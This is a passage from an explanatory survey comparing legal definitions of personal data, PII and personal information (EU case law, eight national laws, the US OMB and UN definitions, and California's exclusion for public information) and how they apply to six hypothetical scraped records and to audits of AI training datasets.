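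International bodies have made more progress on common principles than on common definitions. *Principles underpinning privacy and the protection of personal data* (Brian Nougrères, 2022) looks for shared rules on matters such as consent and transparency in seven instruments, including the GDPR, Convention 108 and the UN's 1990 guidelines. *Policy Strategy Working Group 1* (Global Privacy Assembly, 2021), a report from an international forum of privacy regulators, lists "common definitions of key data protection terms" as something for the group to consider developing.

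### What "relating to" means

Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to a person who is identified or identifiable. People who build datasets usually concentrate on whether the person can be identified, but there have also been disputes over whether information relates to a person.

In 2007, an advisory group of EU data protection regulators proposed that information can relate to someone through its content, purpose or result. A medical record relates to the patient through its content. A log of calls from an office phone may relate to an employee through its purpose if the employer uses it to check on them. The group's example of a result was a satellite system that tracks a company's taxis to send the nearest one to a customer. The data are about cars, but the system can affect the drivers because the company could also use the data to see whether they were speeding.

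The Court of Justice of the European Union at first took a more cautious approach. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see officials' internal memos about their cases. The Court held that the facts about the applicants in these memos were personal data, but the legal analysis was not. It regarded the analysis as information about how the authority applied the law, even though the outcome could determine whether someone stayed in the country.

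The leading case is *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked the professional body that ran it for a copy of his script. The body refused because it said the script was not personal data. The Court disagreed, holding that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its "content, purpose or effect". The script met all three tests. Its content reflected Nowak's knowledge and reasoning, its purpose was to assess his abilities, and its effect could be to keep him out of the profession.

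The Court also held that the examiner's comments were Nowak's personal data, because they were opinions about his performance. The comments were the examiner's personal data as well, but the exam questions were not Nowak's. *Nowak* is hard to reconcile with *YS*, since a legal analysis of someone's application also assesses their case and affects their future. The Court distinguished the two cases partly by what access would achieve, but it did not overrule *YS*.

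A single record can thus relate to several people. Record E contains personal data about the writer and the two children, who had no part in writing it. Data need to meet only one of the three tests to relate to a person. A company that scrapes Record E to teach a model about document layout is not trying to assess the family, but the résumé still relates to them because of its content.

The Court went further in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), a case about comments that shareholders and creditors submitted after a Spanish bank failed. It held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, so there was no need to examine each comment's content, purpose and effect. By the same reasoning, a forum post that recommends a brand of bicycle tyre relates to its writer even if it contains nothing else about them. Much web text consists of people's opinions, so it easily meets the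 first condition, and whether it is personal data depends almost entirely on whether someone could identify the writer.

### Eight national definitions

The following national laws define personal data: the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, which works alongside the UK GDPR; China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021); Brazil's General Data Protection Law (2018); South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (2013); Australia's Privacy Act 1988; India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023; Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information (2003, since amended); and Canada's federal private-sector law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (2000).

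| Country | Term | Linking words | Identifiability wording | Companies as subjects? | The dead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Personal data | "relating to" | Identified or identifiable, directly or indirectly | No | No |
| China | Personal information | "related to" (in translation) | Identified or identifiable; excludes anonymised information | No | Close relatives can exercise some rights |
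| Brazil | Personal data | "relating to" (in translation) | Identified or identifiable | No | Law is silent; regulator says no |
| South Africa | Personal information | "relating to" | Identifiable | Yes, where applicable | No |
| Australia | Personal information | "about" | Identified or "reasonably identifiable" | No | No |
| India | Personal data | "about" | Identifiable "by or in relation to" the data | No | A nominee can exercise the person's rights |
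| Japan | Personal information | "relating to" or "about", depending on the translation | Identifies a specific individual, alone or after easy matching with other information, or contains an official identification code | No | No |
| Canada | Personal information | "about" | Identifiable | No | Apparently, for up to 20 years |

A law's use of "personal data" or "personal information" doesn't reliably indicate how broad its definition is. China defines "personal information" much as the UK defines "personal data". Japan uses both terms, and defines "personal data" as personal information in a database organised so that users can search it for particular people. A raw web crawl could therefore contain a lot of personal information under Japanese law, but it is less clear whether any of it would be personal data. Most of the laws apply to information in any form, but India's covers only digital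 data. Rules that the Indian government issued in November 2025 postponed most of the law's duties until May 2027.

Whether a law defines personal data as information **"about" or "relating to"** a person can change what the law covers. In 2013, the Australian journalist Ben Grubb asked the phone company Telstra for the metadata it held on his mobile phone use. A tribunal decided that some of the network data were about the service Telstra provided and not about Grubb. The privacy commissioner appealed, and in 2017 the Federal Court held that "about an individual" is a separate requirement, so information that could help identify someone is not personal information unless that person is also one of its subjects.

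Canada's Federal Court of Appeal had reached a similar result in 2006, under a law for government bodies that uses the same phrase. The court held that recordings of air traffic controllers talking to pilots were not about the controllers, even if the controllers were identifiable, because they were discussing aircraft, weather and runways. Under the EU's approach, such recordings would very likely relate to the controllers if an investigator used them to assess how well a controller had done the job.

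Where a law covers information "about" a person, an internet provider or website could argue that the log entry in Record B is about a connection and not a person. That argument is weaker for Record C, in which the writer describes their own life. The Australian government has agreed in principle to replace "about" with "relates to", but Parliament's 2024 amendments to the Privacy Act kept "about". India's new law also uses "about", and the courts there have had little opportunity to interpret it.

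Authorities' interpretations of **identifiability** differ more than the wording of the laws. Canada's law says only "identifiable", but the Federal Court held in 2008, again under the law for government bodies, that this requires a "serious possibility" of identifying someone from the information, alone or with other available information. Japan's requirement of easy matching looks stricter. Its regulator considers matching easy if an organisation could do it by ordinary methods in the normal course of its work, and generally not if it would have to make enquiries to another business. An AI company whose staff search the web every day might therefore find it easy to match Record C with a newspaper interview, while a company that would need an internet provider's records to match Record B probably would not.

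**Companies** are data subjects only in South Africa, and only where the law's provisions can sensibly apply to them. If the chess club in Record A were a South African company, its contact details could be personal information, even on a page that named no member. The General Assembly left this option open in 1990, but later UN texts refer only to natural persons.

Data protection laws differ in how they treat **the dead**. The GDPR does not apply to them, although EU member states can make their own rules. China allows close relatives to access, correct or delete a dead person's information for their own lawful interests, unless the person arranged otherwise. India lets people nominate someone to exercise their rights after they die. Canada's law lets organisations disclose personal information without consent 20 years after the person's death or 100 years after the record was created,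 whichever comes first, which suggests that the law still protects people after they die.

A scraped page rarely shows whether the people on it are still alive, and family trees like those Subramani and colleagues found in C4 include both living and dead people. Information about a dead person can also be personal data about someone else. For example, Fabry disease is hereditary, and a father who has it passes the gene variant to all of his daughters. If the bus driver in Record C were a man who had since died, the post would still reveal something about the health of any daughters he had, and they could be easy to find in a small town.

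## Where do the US and UN notions give different answers about the same record?

OMB's federal definition of PII and the UN's definition of personal data give much the same results for the kinds of records that web crawls collect. Writers on data protection often treat PII as the narrower term, which is true of many US statutes but describes OMB's definition poorly. The most important disagreement about scraped data is over "publicly available information". California and Oregon exclude it from their privacy laws, while OMB's and the UN's definitions have no such exclusion.

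### The federal and UN wordings side by side

OMB defines PII as information that can help reveal who someone is. The UN defines personal data as information relating to an identifiable person, which can include information that doesn't help identify anyone.

Suppose another forum user replies to Record C, the anonymous health post, saying that people with Fabry disease shouldn't drive school buses. The reply relates to the driver, so it is personal data about the driver if anyone could realistically identify them. But the reply doesn't help anyone identify the driver, because it only repeats details from the post. If a curator stores the reply separately and shortens it to "you shouldn't be driving", it contains no identifying detail, so it is not PII on a literal reading of OMB's sentence.

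The same difference affects how curators clean a dataset. Deleting every name and email address from a forum archive removes much of the PII in the literal sense. The users' posts about their health, politics and families are still personal data if someone could identify the users from their writing or from another copy of the forum.

Federal agencies don't seem to read the definition so literally, and OMB describes the term as "necessarily broad". Its 2017 memorandum lists examples of PII that agencies hold, including names, places of employment, precise locations and medical history. A medical history rarely reveals who someone is, so OMB presumably includes it because it is attached to an identified patient. Under that reading, which NIST's guide also uses, the reply to Record C is PII too if someone could connect it to the driver through the original thread.

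In some cases OMB's wording may be broader than the UN's. It covers information that someone "can" use to trace an identity, while the United Nations bulletin for the Secretariat considers only "means likely to be used". If an investigator could trace a forum user only with months of work and a court order, the user's posts might be PII but not personal data. The difference may be small in practice, because agencies have to assess the specific risk of identification and would probably give little weight to far-fetched methods.

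Some information can also identify a person without obviously being about them. Many cameras write their serial number into each image file, so anyone who finds the same number in an unattributed photograph and in those on a named person's website can guess who took it. The number can clearly help to trace an identity. It is less clear whether it "relates to" the photographer or only to the camera, since the UN texts don't explain the phrase. The EU's court would probably consider how someone uses the number, as it did with the exam script in *Nowak*.

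### Closed lists, open lists and an international standard

The UN's definition differs much more from the US statutes that use a closed list. The Massachusetts breach-notification law protects a name only alongside certain identity or financial numbers, so it does not cover a blog that contains none of them, even if someone describes their illness, religion and divorce there under their full name. Under the UN bulletin, all of this is personal data, and the parts about illness and religion are sensitive.

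A definition that lists specific items can still be broad. California's law on customer records, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lists more than a dozen items, from signatures to insurance policy numbers, but only as examples. Its definition covers any information that someone could associate with a particular person. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) includes everything in that definition among its own examples, according to the California Legislature's *AB-1008 California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024).

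The term "PII" can also be as broad as "personal data". ISO/IEC 29100, an international privacy framework for information technology, defines "PII" as information that someone can use to identify the person it relates to, or that is or might be directly or indirectly linked to a person. The reply to Record C would be PII under this definition, with no need to debate how literally to read it. In a datasheet that cites no definition, "PII" could therefore mean anything from a name beside a card number to any remark about an identifiable person.

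### The six records under four definitions

The table below shows how each definition applies to a record held by an organisation that has to follow it. The people in the records are assumed to live in California because the state's law, the CCPA, covers only residents. The Massachusetts list serves as the typical breach law. The California column shows separately whether the CCPA's exclusion for public information is likely to apply.

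| Record | Federal PII | Breach-law list | California "personal information" | UN personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: name and email address on a chess club's page | Yes | No | Meets the definition; exclusion probably applies | Yes |
| B: IP address and time in a forum post | Possibly | No | Possibly meets the definition; exclusion doubtful | Possibly |
| C: unsigned post about a rare disease | Probably | No | Probably meets the definition; exclusion probably applies | Probably, and sensitive |
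| D: captioned news photograph of a minister | Yes | No | Meets the definition; exclusion almost certainly applies | Yes |
| E: résumé with children's names and birth dates | Yes | No | Meets the definition; exclusion doubtful, especially for the children | Yes |
| F: map of a minority's villages | Probably not | No | Probably not | Probably not, but the Secretariat protects it separately |

The federal and UN columns match in every row, except that the UN applies additional rules to Records C and F. None of the records meets the breach-law definition, but Record E would if the résumé also included a driver's licence number, as some real résumés do.

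Whether **Record B** identifies someone depends on what other records exist. In March 2019, an internet provider could probably have matched the IP address and time to a customer, but it may since have deleted its logs. A person can therefore become harder to identify over time as well as easier. If another page from the same week shows the address next to a username, anyone with a copy of the crawl could connect the two, which might identify the person. California's definition covers information that someone could reasonably link to a household, while the federal and UN definitions both refer to individuals. An IP address that leads to a family's home but not to a particular member could therefore be enough in California.

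**Record C** almost certainly describes only one person, because few people drive a school bus in Eskmouth and Fabry disease is rare. A colleague who knows about the disease would recognise the writer at once, but a stranger would need a source that connects it to a name, such as a newspaper interview or a fundraising page. An agency and a UN office would both have to consider how likely someone is to find such a source. It seems right for both to conclude that someone probably would, given how easily an AI agent can now search. The breach list doesn't cover the post because the post doesn't include a name, and adding medical information to the list, as California has done in its own breach law, would not change that.

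Because of this exclusion, Record C, a post about a disease, could require an impact assessment at the UN Secretariat but have no protection under the CCPA. The writer posted it on an open forum, so a business could argue that the writer made the information public. The digest of a bill to amend the CCPA, the California Legislature's *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2025), confirms that existing law does not treat sensitive information as sensitive or personal if it is publicly available.

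**Record D** is contested because it shows a public official at a public event. Neither OMB's definition nor the UN's makes an exception for officials, so the minister's name and face are PII under the first and personal data under the second. The UN bulletin treats political affiliation as sensitive, so the data might also be sensitive if the minister's post reveals their party. That would be a strict reading for a photograph of a hospital opening, but the bulletin makes no exception for well-known facts.

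In California, a news photograph is a clear example of "widely distributed media". The CCPA also excludes "lawfully obtained, truthful information that is a matter of public concern", which would probably cover the caption as well. The minister's face may be treated differently, because biometric information that a business collects without a person's knowledge does not count as publicly available. The act's definition of biometric information includes images of faces from which software can extract a faceprint, if the business uses or intends to use them to establish identity. A company that trained a face recognition system on the photograph might therefore be unable to rely on its being public, while one that trained a caption generator probably could. But the biometric limit applies only to "publicly available" information, so the face recognition company could still argue that the photograph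 is a matter of public concern.

**Record F** usually doesn't help anyone identify a person. Someone who already has a register of residents could use the record to guess which residents belong to the minority, but this adds a fact about people who are already identified. The resulting list of names and probable ethnic origins would clearly be personal data, and the CCPA's definition expressly includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of a consumer. The map itself would still relate to places and groups, unless a village consisted of a single household.

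California and the UN treat group information in nearly opposite ways. The United Nations bulletin gives some protection to Record F, the map, because its context makes it dangerous. The CCPA excludes "aggregate consumer information" from its definition of personal information. This means information about a group that has had individual identities removed and can't reasonably be linked to a consumer or household. The map fits that category only loosely, since it may never have contained identities, but the act has no provision for information that could endanger a group without identifying its members.

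### What counts as publicly available

Under the federal and UN definitions, publication does not stop information from being protected, and can make it more likely to qualify. The United Nations bulletin includes "data already available" among the means of identifying someone, so a public interview with the bus driver is a reason to treat Record C as personal data. Under OMB's memorandum, information can become PII when other information becomes available from any source. OMB also gives the accidental posting of PII on a public website as an example of a breach, which implies that information does not stop being PII when it is posted.

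EU law takes the same position. The GDPR's exception for sensitive data that the person has "manifestly made public" only lifts the special prohibition on processing such data, as Hong and colleagues explain. The data are still personal data, and a controller still needs a legal basis for using them. The exception applies only to what people publish about themselves, so it would not cover a news article about someone else's illness.

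California's exclusion is part of the definition of personal information, so information that qualifies is outside the act altogether. According to the text published by the California Legislature, information is publicly available if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It comes from federal, state or local government records that an official body has lawfully made available.
- The business has a "reasonable basis to believe" that the consumer lawfully made it available to the general public, or that it lawfully comes from widely distributed media.
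- The consumer disclosed it to another person, who then made it available, and the consumer had not restricted it to a specific audience.

Oregon has a similar exclusion, quoted by Hong and colleagues, for government records, widely distributed media, and information that a controller "reasonably has understood" a consumer to have lawfully made public.

Under both laws, whether a record counts as personal information therefore depends partly on how the information became public and what the business could reasonably believe about it. A company that copies Record E from the writer's own website has good reason to think the writer published it, but a company that finds the same image in a leaked recruitment database does not. Only the second company would hold personal information, even if the two files were identical.

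### Can a web scraper have a "reasonable basis"?

Hong and colleagues argue that indiscriminate scraping cannot meet this standard. A crawler can record that a page loaded without a password, but not whether the person described on it posted the information or whom they meant to reach. Nobody can check billions of items afterwards, so a business that collects everything a crawler can reach has no real grounds for believing that any particular person chose to make their information public.

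Their audit supports the practical part of this argument. The copy of the military document with a social security number came from an image host, not from the social media account that first posted it, so the researchers could tell little from its location about who had published it or why. Another site, which supplied about 0.4% of CommonPool's images, displayed a login page when the researchers visited it in 2025. They could not tell whether the login page was there when Common Crawl collected the links. If it was, the images may never have been publicly available in the legal sense.

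The paper also interprets "widely distributed media" narrowly, to mean journalism and deliberate public communications such as letters to the editor, so a forum thread would not qualify just because a search engine can find it. This interpretation seems sensible because the phrase would otherwise cover almost every web page, and the condition about the consumer's own publication would have little purpose. But the statute does not limit the phrase to journalism, and a business could argue that a very popular social media platform distributes information more widely than most newspapers.

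A weakness of the argument is that it treats the dataset as a unit, while the exclusion applies to the information in it. Hong and colleagues conclude that CommonPool "does not qualify" as publicly available data, but elsewhere they accept that some of it probably does, including images from news sites. CommonPool records the web address of every image, which can provide some grounds for a belief about the image's source. A business that finds Record D on a newspaper's website doesn't need to check with the photographer. It would find it much harder to justify believing that the writer of Record E had posted the résumé to an anonymous image host.

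California's rule on government records also lacks the reasonable-basis condition. If a state lawfully published the voter rolls that researchers found in C4, the exclusion could cover them even if the scraper collected them carelessly. It might be hard to establish whether the publication was lawful, because the copy in a crawl may come from a private site that obtained the rolls under restrictions.

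The paper's reading of the clause about restricted audiences is also questionable. Hong and colleagues treat it as a limit on the whole exclusion, so anything a consumer shared with a limited audience stays protected. In the statute, the clause is part of an additional way for information to count as public. If the writer of Record E sent the résumé to a recruiter without restricting who could see it, and the recruiter posted it online, the exclusion might apply even though the writer never published anything. The writer could argue that sending a résumé to a recruiter itself restricts it to a specific audience, and the statute does not settle whether it does.

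The children in Record E have a better argument. They disclosed nothing, and a parent who lists their birth dates for an employer has not obviously made them public on the children's behalf. Hong and colleagues go further for Oregon, stating that children's data require consent "regardless of source". This is hard to reconcile with their account of the act, which excludes publicly available information from personal data. If a child's details are excluded, they are not personal data, and it is unclear how they could still be sensitive personal data.

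The paper cites no court ruling that applies the reasonable-basis standard to a web crawl. Its argument is most convincing for image hosts and for forums where users can limit their audience, and least convincing for news sites and official records. A business that has never separated these sources would struggle to justify relying on the exclusion for a whole dataset, though it might still be able to justify it for the record a consumer complained about.

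### Does the purpose of publication matter?

California's current statute does not limit its exclusion to uses that match the purpose for which someone published the information, although Hong and colleagues also claim that it does. Such a limit would be a serious obstacle to training on scraped data, since hardly anyone who posted a photograph in 2015 did so to help train an image generator.

The claim may derive from the original 2018 act, which limited "publicly available" information to government records. Information lost that status if a business used it for a purpose incompatible with the government's purpose in maintaining it and making it available. Legislators deleted this purpose test in 2019, according to the digest of an amending bill with the same title as the act, the California Legislature's *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2019). Businesses never had to apply the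 test because the act took effect on 1 January 2020. Even the original act would not have excluded a photograph on a personal blog, because the exclusion then applied only to government records.

In 2020, California voters approved a ballot measure that broadened the exclusion to include information from consumers and the media. The current text has no purpose test for any of these sources. The CCPA restricts the purposes for which businesses may use personal information, but those restrictions don't apply to excluded information because it is not personal information.

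The purpose test is better understood as a proposal. Hong and colleagues recommend that states let businesses use public data only in ways compatible with the context in which someone disclosed it, and that states not presume model training is compatible without consent. Under their draft, scraped data would fall within the exclusion for publicly available data only if the controller could show that the person knowingly permitted unrestricted reuse and that the website's terms allowed scraping. Few scraped records would meet those conditions, since people rarely state that they permit every use of what they post. Sensitive data, including children's data, would never count as publicly available.

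California's legislators have considered a more modest change. As amended in June 2026, SB 435 would have deleted the clause about information that other people pass on. It would also have removed the reference to what a business reasonably believes, apparently so that the exclusion would depend on how the information actually became public. A committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, and the exclusion remains in place.

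### The dispute over a broad exclusion

The strongest legal argument for excluding public information is the US Constitution's protection of free speech. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a state generally may not punish a newspaper for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information of public significance. California's exclusion for truthful matters of public concern closely resembles that wording. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court treated creating and sharing information as speech and struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records showing what doctors prescribed. A law that stopped companies from copying public facts might well face a similar challenge.

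A clear exclusion can also be defended on practical grounds. It spares historians, search engines, archives and people checking a politician's record from having to justify each reuse of facts about named individuals, whom they often have no way to ask for permission. If Record D were protected in the same way as a medical file, a business that kept an archive of news photographs might have to consider a deletion request from any minister who disliked an old picture.

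These arguments support some protection for reuse, but not necessarily an exclusion from the definition. European law counts the minister's photograph as personal data and then provides exemptions for journalism, research and archives. It can therefore treat a newspaper differently from a company that builds a face recognition database, even when both hold the same image. But anyone who reuses public facts has to work out whether an exemption applies, which is easier for a large company than for an amateur historian. It is also unclear how far the US speech cases apply to copying billions of pages to train a model, since those cases concerned publication and marketing.

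In *The Great Scrape*, Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue against a broad exclusion. According to Hong and colleagues' summary, they argue that scrapers ignore nearly all the usual principles of privacy law, because scrapers collect data without notice, consent or a specified purpose and then use it in ways that nobody anticipated when posting it. Solove and Hartzog also reject the idea that people lose their privacy interest in information once others can see it. Much public information is scattered and hard to find, which protects people until someone gathers it in one place.

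US law sometimes recognizes a privacy interest in information that is already public. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a person had a privacy interest in an FBI summary of their criminal record, even though the individual events were already in public court files. The Court saw a clear difference between a compiled summary and papers spread across courthouses around the country. The case was about whether the government had to release a file, so it doesn't prevent a private company from compiling one.

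The main disagreement is whether to judge each fact separately or the collection as a whole. The free speech argument is persuasive for a single item, such as the email address in Record A, which the chess club put online so that people would write to it. Solove and Hartzog are more persuasive about a searchable file that combines ten million such addresses with their owners' forum posts and photographs. California's exclusion applies to each item separately, so it largely does not address this second concern. The act partly addresses it elsewhere, because inferences about a person can count as personal information. Hong and colleagues argue that labels and other data a curator derives from scraped material are not "publicly available" in origin, so a company's guess about someone's health could be protected even if the posts it was based on were not.

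India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 also excludes personal data that the person has made public or caused someone else to make public, or that someone else was legally required to publish. Its example is a blogger who reveals personal details on social media while discussing their views. Unlike California's law, the act does not refer to what a business reasonably believes, so a scraper who wrongly assumes that someone posted their own résumé would seem to have no defence based on that belief. It also has no general exception for data published in the media. The writer of Record C would lose protection in India much as in California. But the minister in Record D might keep it because a newspaper published the photograph, unless inviting the press to the hospital opening counts as causing its publication.

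## Why do dataset auditors say "personal information" instead?

Auditors say they use "personal information" instead of "PII" or "personal data" because it can span different countries' conflicting definitions and lets them report what a dataset contains without first deciding which laws apply. Both reasons favour a broad term, but they don't ensure that auditors apply it to the same records.

### One term for every law, or a term outside the law

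Legal terms differ between countries, so Subramani and colleagues use "personal information" for all of them in their 2023 paper. Subramani, Ghate and Diab kept the term in 2026 for the same reason. Taken literally, the term covers anything that at least one of the legal definitions covers, so it would become broader whenever a country adopted a broader law.

Hong and colleagues avoid "personal data" because its meaning depends on the statute, and they wanted to keep their audit separate from the law. They look instead for information that identifies someone, which in their images and captions means a face or a name. They count a celebrity's name, for example, even though a statute might exclude it as publicly available. Counting public information lets them ask afterwards whether privacy law covers what anyone can find on the web. It also lets them try to show that indiscriminate scraping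 can't respect "contextual integrity", the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it.

The two approaches give different results for Record C, the unsigned post about a rare disease. The post probably meets the UN definition, which would make it personal information in the 2023 sense, but it contains neither a name nor a face. The results can also differ for dead people. Hong and colleagues removed deceased figures from their list of celebrity names, but a term that covers all national laws would have to include some dead people, since Canada's law seems to protect them.

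### Six classes and four levels of risk

Subramani and colleagues also propose a taxonomy, which they describe as the first of its kind for personal information. It has six classes:

- Birth-centered information is true of a person at birth and mostly hard or impossible to change, such as nationality, gender or caste.
- Society-centered information usually develops during a person's life, and many countries define it as a special status. Immunisation status is an example.
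- Social-based information concerns membership of a group, such as a softball team or the students of a particular university.
- Character-based information is a sequence of letters and numbers that often points to one person or a few, and that rarely changes, such as a credit card number or an email address.
- Records-based information is a lasting document, on paper or in electronic form, that is not generally available but could reasonably identify someone. Health and financial records are examples.
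- Situation-based information pinpoints a particular situation, such as a date, a time or a GPS location, and can identify someone in combination with other details.

The four risk levels depend on how many people the information points to and whether it is sensitive. Information that applies only to a large group is low risk. Information about a small group is medium risk, or high risk if it is sensitive. Information that identifies one person is high risk, or extreme risk if it is sensitive. The authors don't specify how small a group must be or what counts as sensitive.

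The table below applies the taxonomy to the six records.

| Record | Classes that fit | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| A: name and email address on a chess club's page | Character-based; social-based if it shows membership | High |
| B: IP address and time in a forum post | Character-based and situation-based | High if the address leads to one person, medium if it leads to a household |
| C: unsigned post about a rare disease | Birth-centered (the inherited disease), social-based (the job), situation-based (the town) | Extreme if the details point to one person, otherwise high |
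| D: captioned news photograph of a minister | Character-based (the name), social-based (the government), situation-based (the event) | High; extreme if a political role is sensitive |
| E: résumé with children's names and birth dates | Character-based, birth-centered, social-based and situation-based | High; extreme if any detail is sensitive |
| F: map of a minority's villages | None fits well | Low or high, depending on the size of the group |

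Some of these placements are awkward. The authors treat names as character-based, although names have no fixed format and no search pattern they wrote for them was useful. The résumé in Record E looks like a record, but it is on an open image host, and the records-based class is for documents that are not generally available. That condition would also exclude most documents that a crawler can reach. None of the classes mentions faces, because the authors developed the taxonomy for text.

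Record C could reach the highest risk level, although search patterns would miss it. The authors searched for character-based information because it combines high risk with a recognisable format. They call the class "high" risk in one place and "extreme-risk" in another, but by their definitions, a phone number with nothing sensitive beside it is only high-risk. They add that the risk rises when several types of information appear close together, so it makes more sense to assign a risk level to a whole record than to a class.

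Record F doesn't really fit any of the classes. Ethnic origin and location resemble the birth-centered and situation-based classes, but those describe a person, while the map shows where a group lives. The map is high risk if the villagers count as a small group, because it reveals something sensitive about them, but low risk if they count as a large group, no matter how dangerous it might be to them. The UN Secretariat's policy handles this case better because it accounts for the harm a group could suffer in context.

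### The case for a broad term

A web-scraped dataset contains data about people from many countries, and an auditor often can't tell which law protects each person. Hong and colleagues found 168 résumés whose writers they could match to a public profile or news report. Most had addresses in India or the United States, and a substantial number came from the EU. The US addresses were in 15 states, including California and Oregon, and ten résumés gave no address.

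Job applicants normally say where they live on their résumés, but the writer of an ordinary forum post has no reason to. Even a reliable address may not be enough to determine which law applies, because the GDPR's scope also depends on what the company holding the data does, such as whether it offers services to people in the EU. An auditor who reported only "personal data under the GDPR" would have to guess at these facts for millions of records.

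Readers can also narrow the results of a broad audit to fit a particular law. Hong and colleagues found captions that linked a full name to someone's sexual orientation, religion or race, and sorted them by type of website. A reader who wants to apply California's exclusion for widely distributed media can therefore set aside the captions from news sites. If the auditors had skipped news sites, a reader interested in European law, which has no such exclusion, would need a new audit.

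This works only if auditors record the facts that the laws depend on, such as an item's source and any sign of where the person lives. For example, no one can tell from the total number of email addresses how many belong to Californians.

### Objections

"Personal information" is a defined legal term in California, China, Australia and South Africa. The overlap is most awkward for Hong and colleagues, who reject "personal data" because it is a legal term and then analyse California's definition of "personal information" in the same paper. California's act probably excludes many of the celebrity names in their audit, but a Californian reader could easily assume that the act covers them.

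The best reply is that every common phrase for this kind of information has a legal meaning somewhere, so the most auditors can do is define their term and use it consistently. Hong and colleagues define theirs, though "identifying information" would have described a name or a face more precisely. The overlap with legal terms matters less for Subramani and colleagues, because they intend their term to include what those laws protect.

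A broad label can also suggest legal findings that an audit did not make. A search pattern for email addresses will match sales@example.com, which may not relate to any particular person, so the number of matches can overstate the amount of personal data. The OECD's *AI, data governance and privacy* (2024) warns that AI and privacy specialists understand key concepts differently, and that a lack of co-operation between them could lead to misunderstandings about how far privacy laws reach. Its examples of such concepts include fairness and transparency, and "personal information" seems at least as easy to misread.

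Auditors can reduce this risk by reporting counts separately from legal conclusions. Hong and colleagues present their audit before their legal analysis, and their abstract says only that a large scraped dataset "may contain legally defined personal data". This separation doesn't help when a paper has no legal analysis. Subramani, Ghate and Diab connect their term to the US and UN definitions in one sentence, then study 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers without checking them against either definition. Readers would have expected the same check if the items had been called "PII", so the solution is to state more clearly what they searched for rather than to change the label.

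The third objection is that Subramani and colleagues cite texts from the UN, the EU and six countries for their taxonomy, but don't show which text supports which class. They acknowledge that official definitions rarely give social-based information as an example, and they draw on social psychology to define that class. A reader therefore can't tell which laws would protect social-based information, such as someone's membership of a softball team.

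In the authors' defence, a taxonomy of risks doesn't have to be a statement of the law, and other researchers can add the legal basis. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacySkills*, did something similar for a test of whether AI agents open confidential sources unnecessarily. They compared the lists of sensitive information in the EU's, California's, Brazil's and China's privacy laws:

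| Category | EU | California | Brazil | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religious belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biometric and genetic data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Biometric only |
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Political opinions and union membership | Yes | Union membership only | Yes | Not listed |
| Financial accounts | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
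| Private communications | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Login details and government identity numbers | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

These are eight of Biéchy and colleagues' eleven categories. A category marked "Not listed" may still be protected, because the comparison covers only sensitive information and China's definition is open-ended. The comparison also leaves out some types of data that the laws treat specially, such as criminal records and children's data.

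Even so, the table suggests that auditors and legislators have different priorities. All four laws list health and religion, which people mostly write about in ordinary words. It is mainly California that gives special protection to the numbers and codes auditors search for first. An email address like the one in Record A fits none of the categories unless it comes with a password, but it is still personal data under the general definitions.

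*De-anonymizing Social Networks* (2009) raises a more basic problem with sorting information into types. It argues that PII has "no particular technical meaning", since an algorithm that matches people across datasets can use any kind of detail. The film ratings in the Netflix case identified subscribers, even though they belonged to no obvious class of identifier. The same argument applies to "personal information" and to the six classes. It applies less to the risk levels, which depend on whether a record points to someone rather than on the kind of detail it contains.

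### Papers that kept "PII"

Many dataset papers still use "PII" but don't agree on a definition. *What's In My Big Data?* quotes OMB's superseded 2007 definition, which gives names, social security numbers and biometric records as examples. But the paper counts phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses.

*Dolma* (2024), which describes a public training corpus of three trillion tokens, doesn't define PII in legal terms when explaining its PII filter. It follows the 2023 taxonomy paper in choosing types of PII that software can detect precisely, and chooses the same three types. The filter for *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, covers only email addresses and public IP addresses, because patterns for phone numbers produced too many false matches.

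Researchers who study models and masking tools use other US texts. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023) calls HIPAA's list of identifiers one of the clearest definitions of PII, although the list comes from rules for removing identifiers from health records. The paper then searches for email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) defines PII as information about an individual "maintained by an agency", wording much like that in NIST's guide. Read literally, this definition would exclude almost every conversation the paper aims to mask, because government agencies don't maintain those conversations.

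Some papers use both terms. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) switches to "PII" in its abstract. Hong and colleagues also report finding "personally identifiable information" in their abstract, although they choose their term carefully later in the paper.

The label seems to have little effect on what researchers look for. Subramani, Ghate and Diab chose a term broad enough for every country, but their phone number patterns cover only the United States and Canada. *Dolma* keeps the American term and covers the same three types of information. "PII" is at least familiar to engineers from the names of detection tools and pipeline stages.

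### Other vocabularies since 2025

Recent authors have tried alternatives. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), IBM's catalogue of AI risks, uses "personal information" for both PII and "sensitive personal information". *Detection of Personal Data in Structured Datasets Using a Large Language Model* treats the GDPR's "personal data" as the umbrella term and uses it to label its test data. That ties the label to one well-known text, but it raises the legal question that Hong and colleagues wanted to postpone.

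*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, used to list "PII leakage" as a risk. Its third version broadens the concept and renames it "sensitive-information-leakage". The new name could mislead lawyers, because in most privacy laws "sensitive" refers to a small part of personal data that doesn't include ordinary phone numbers.

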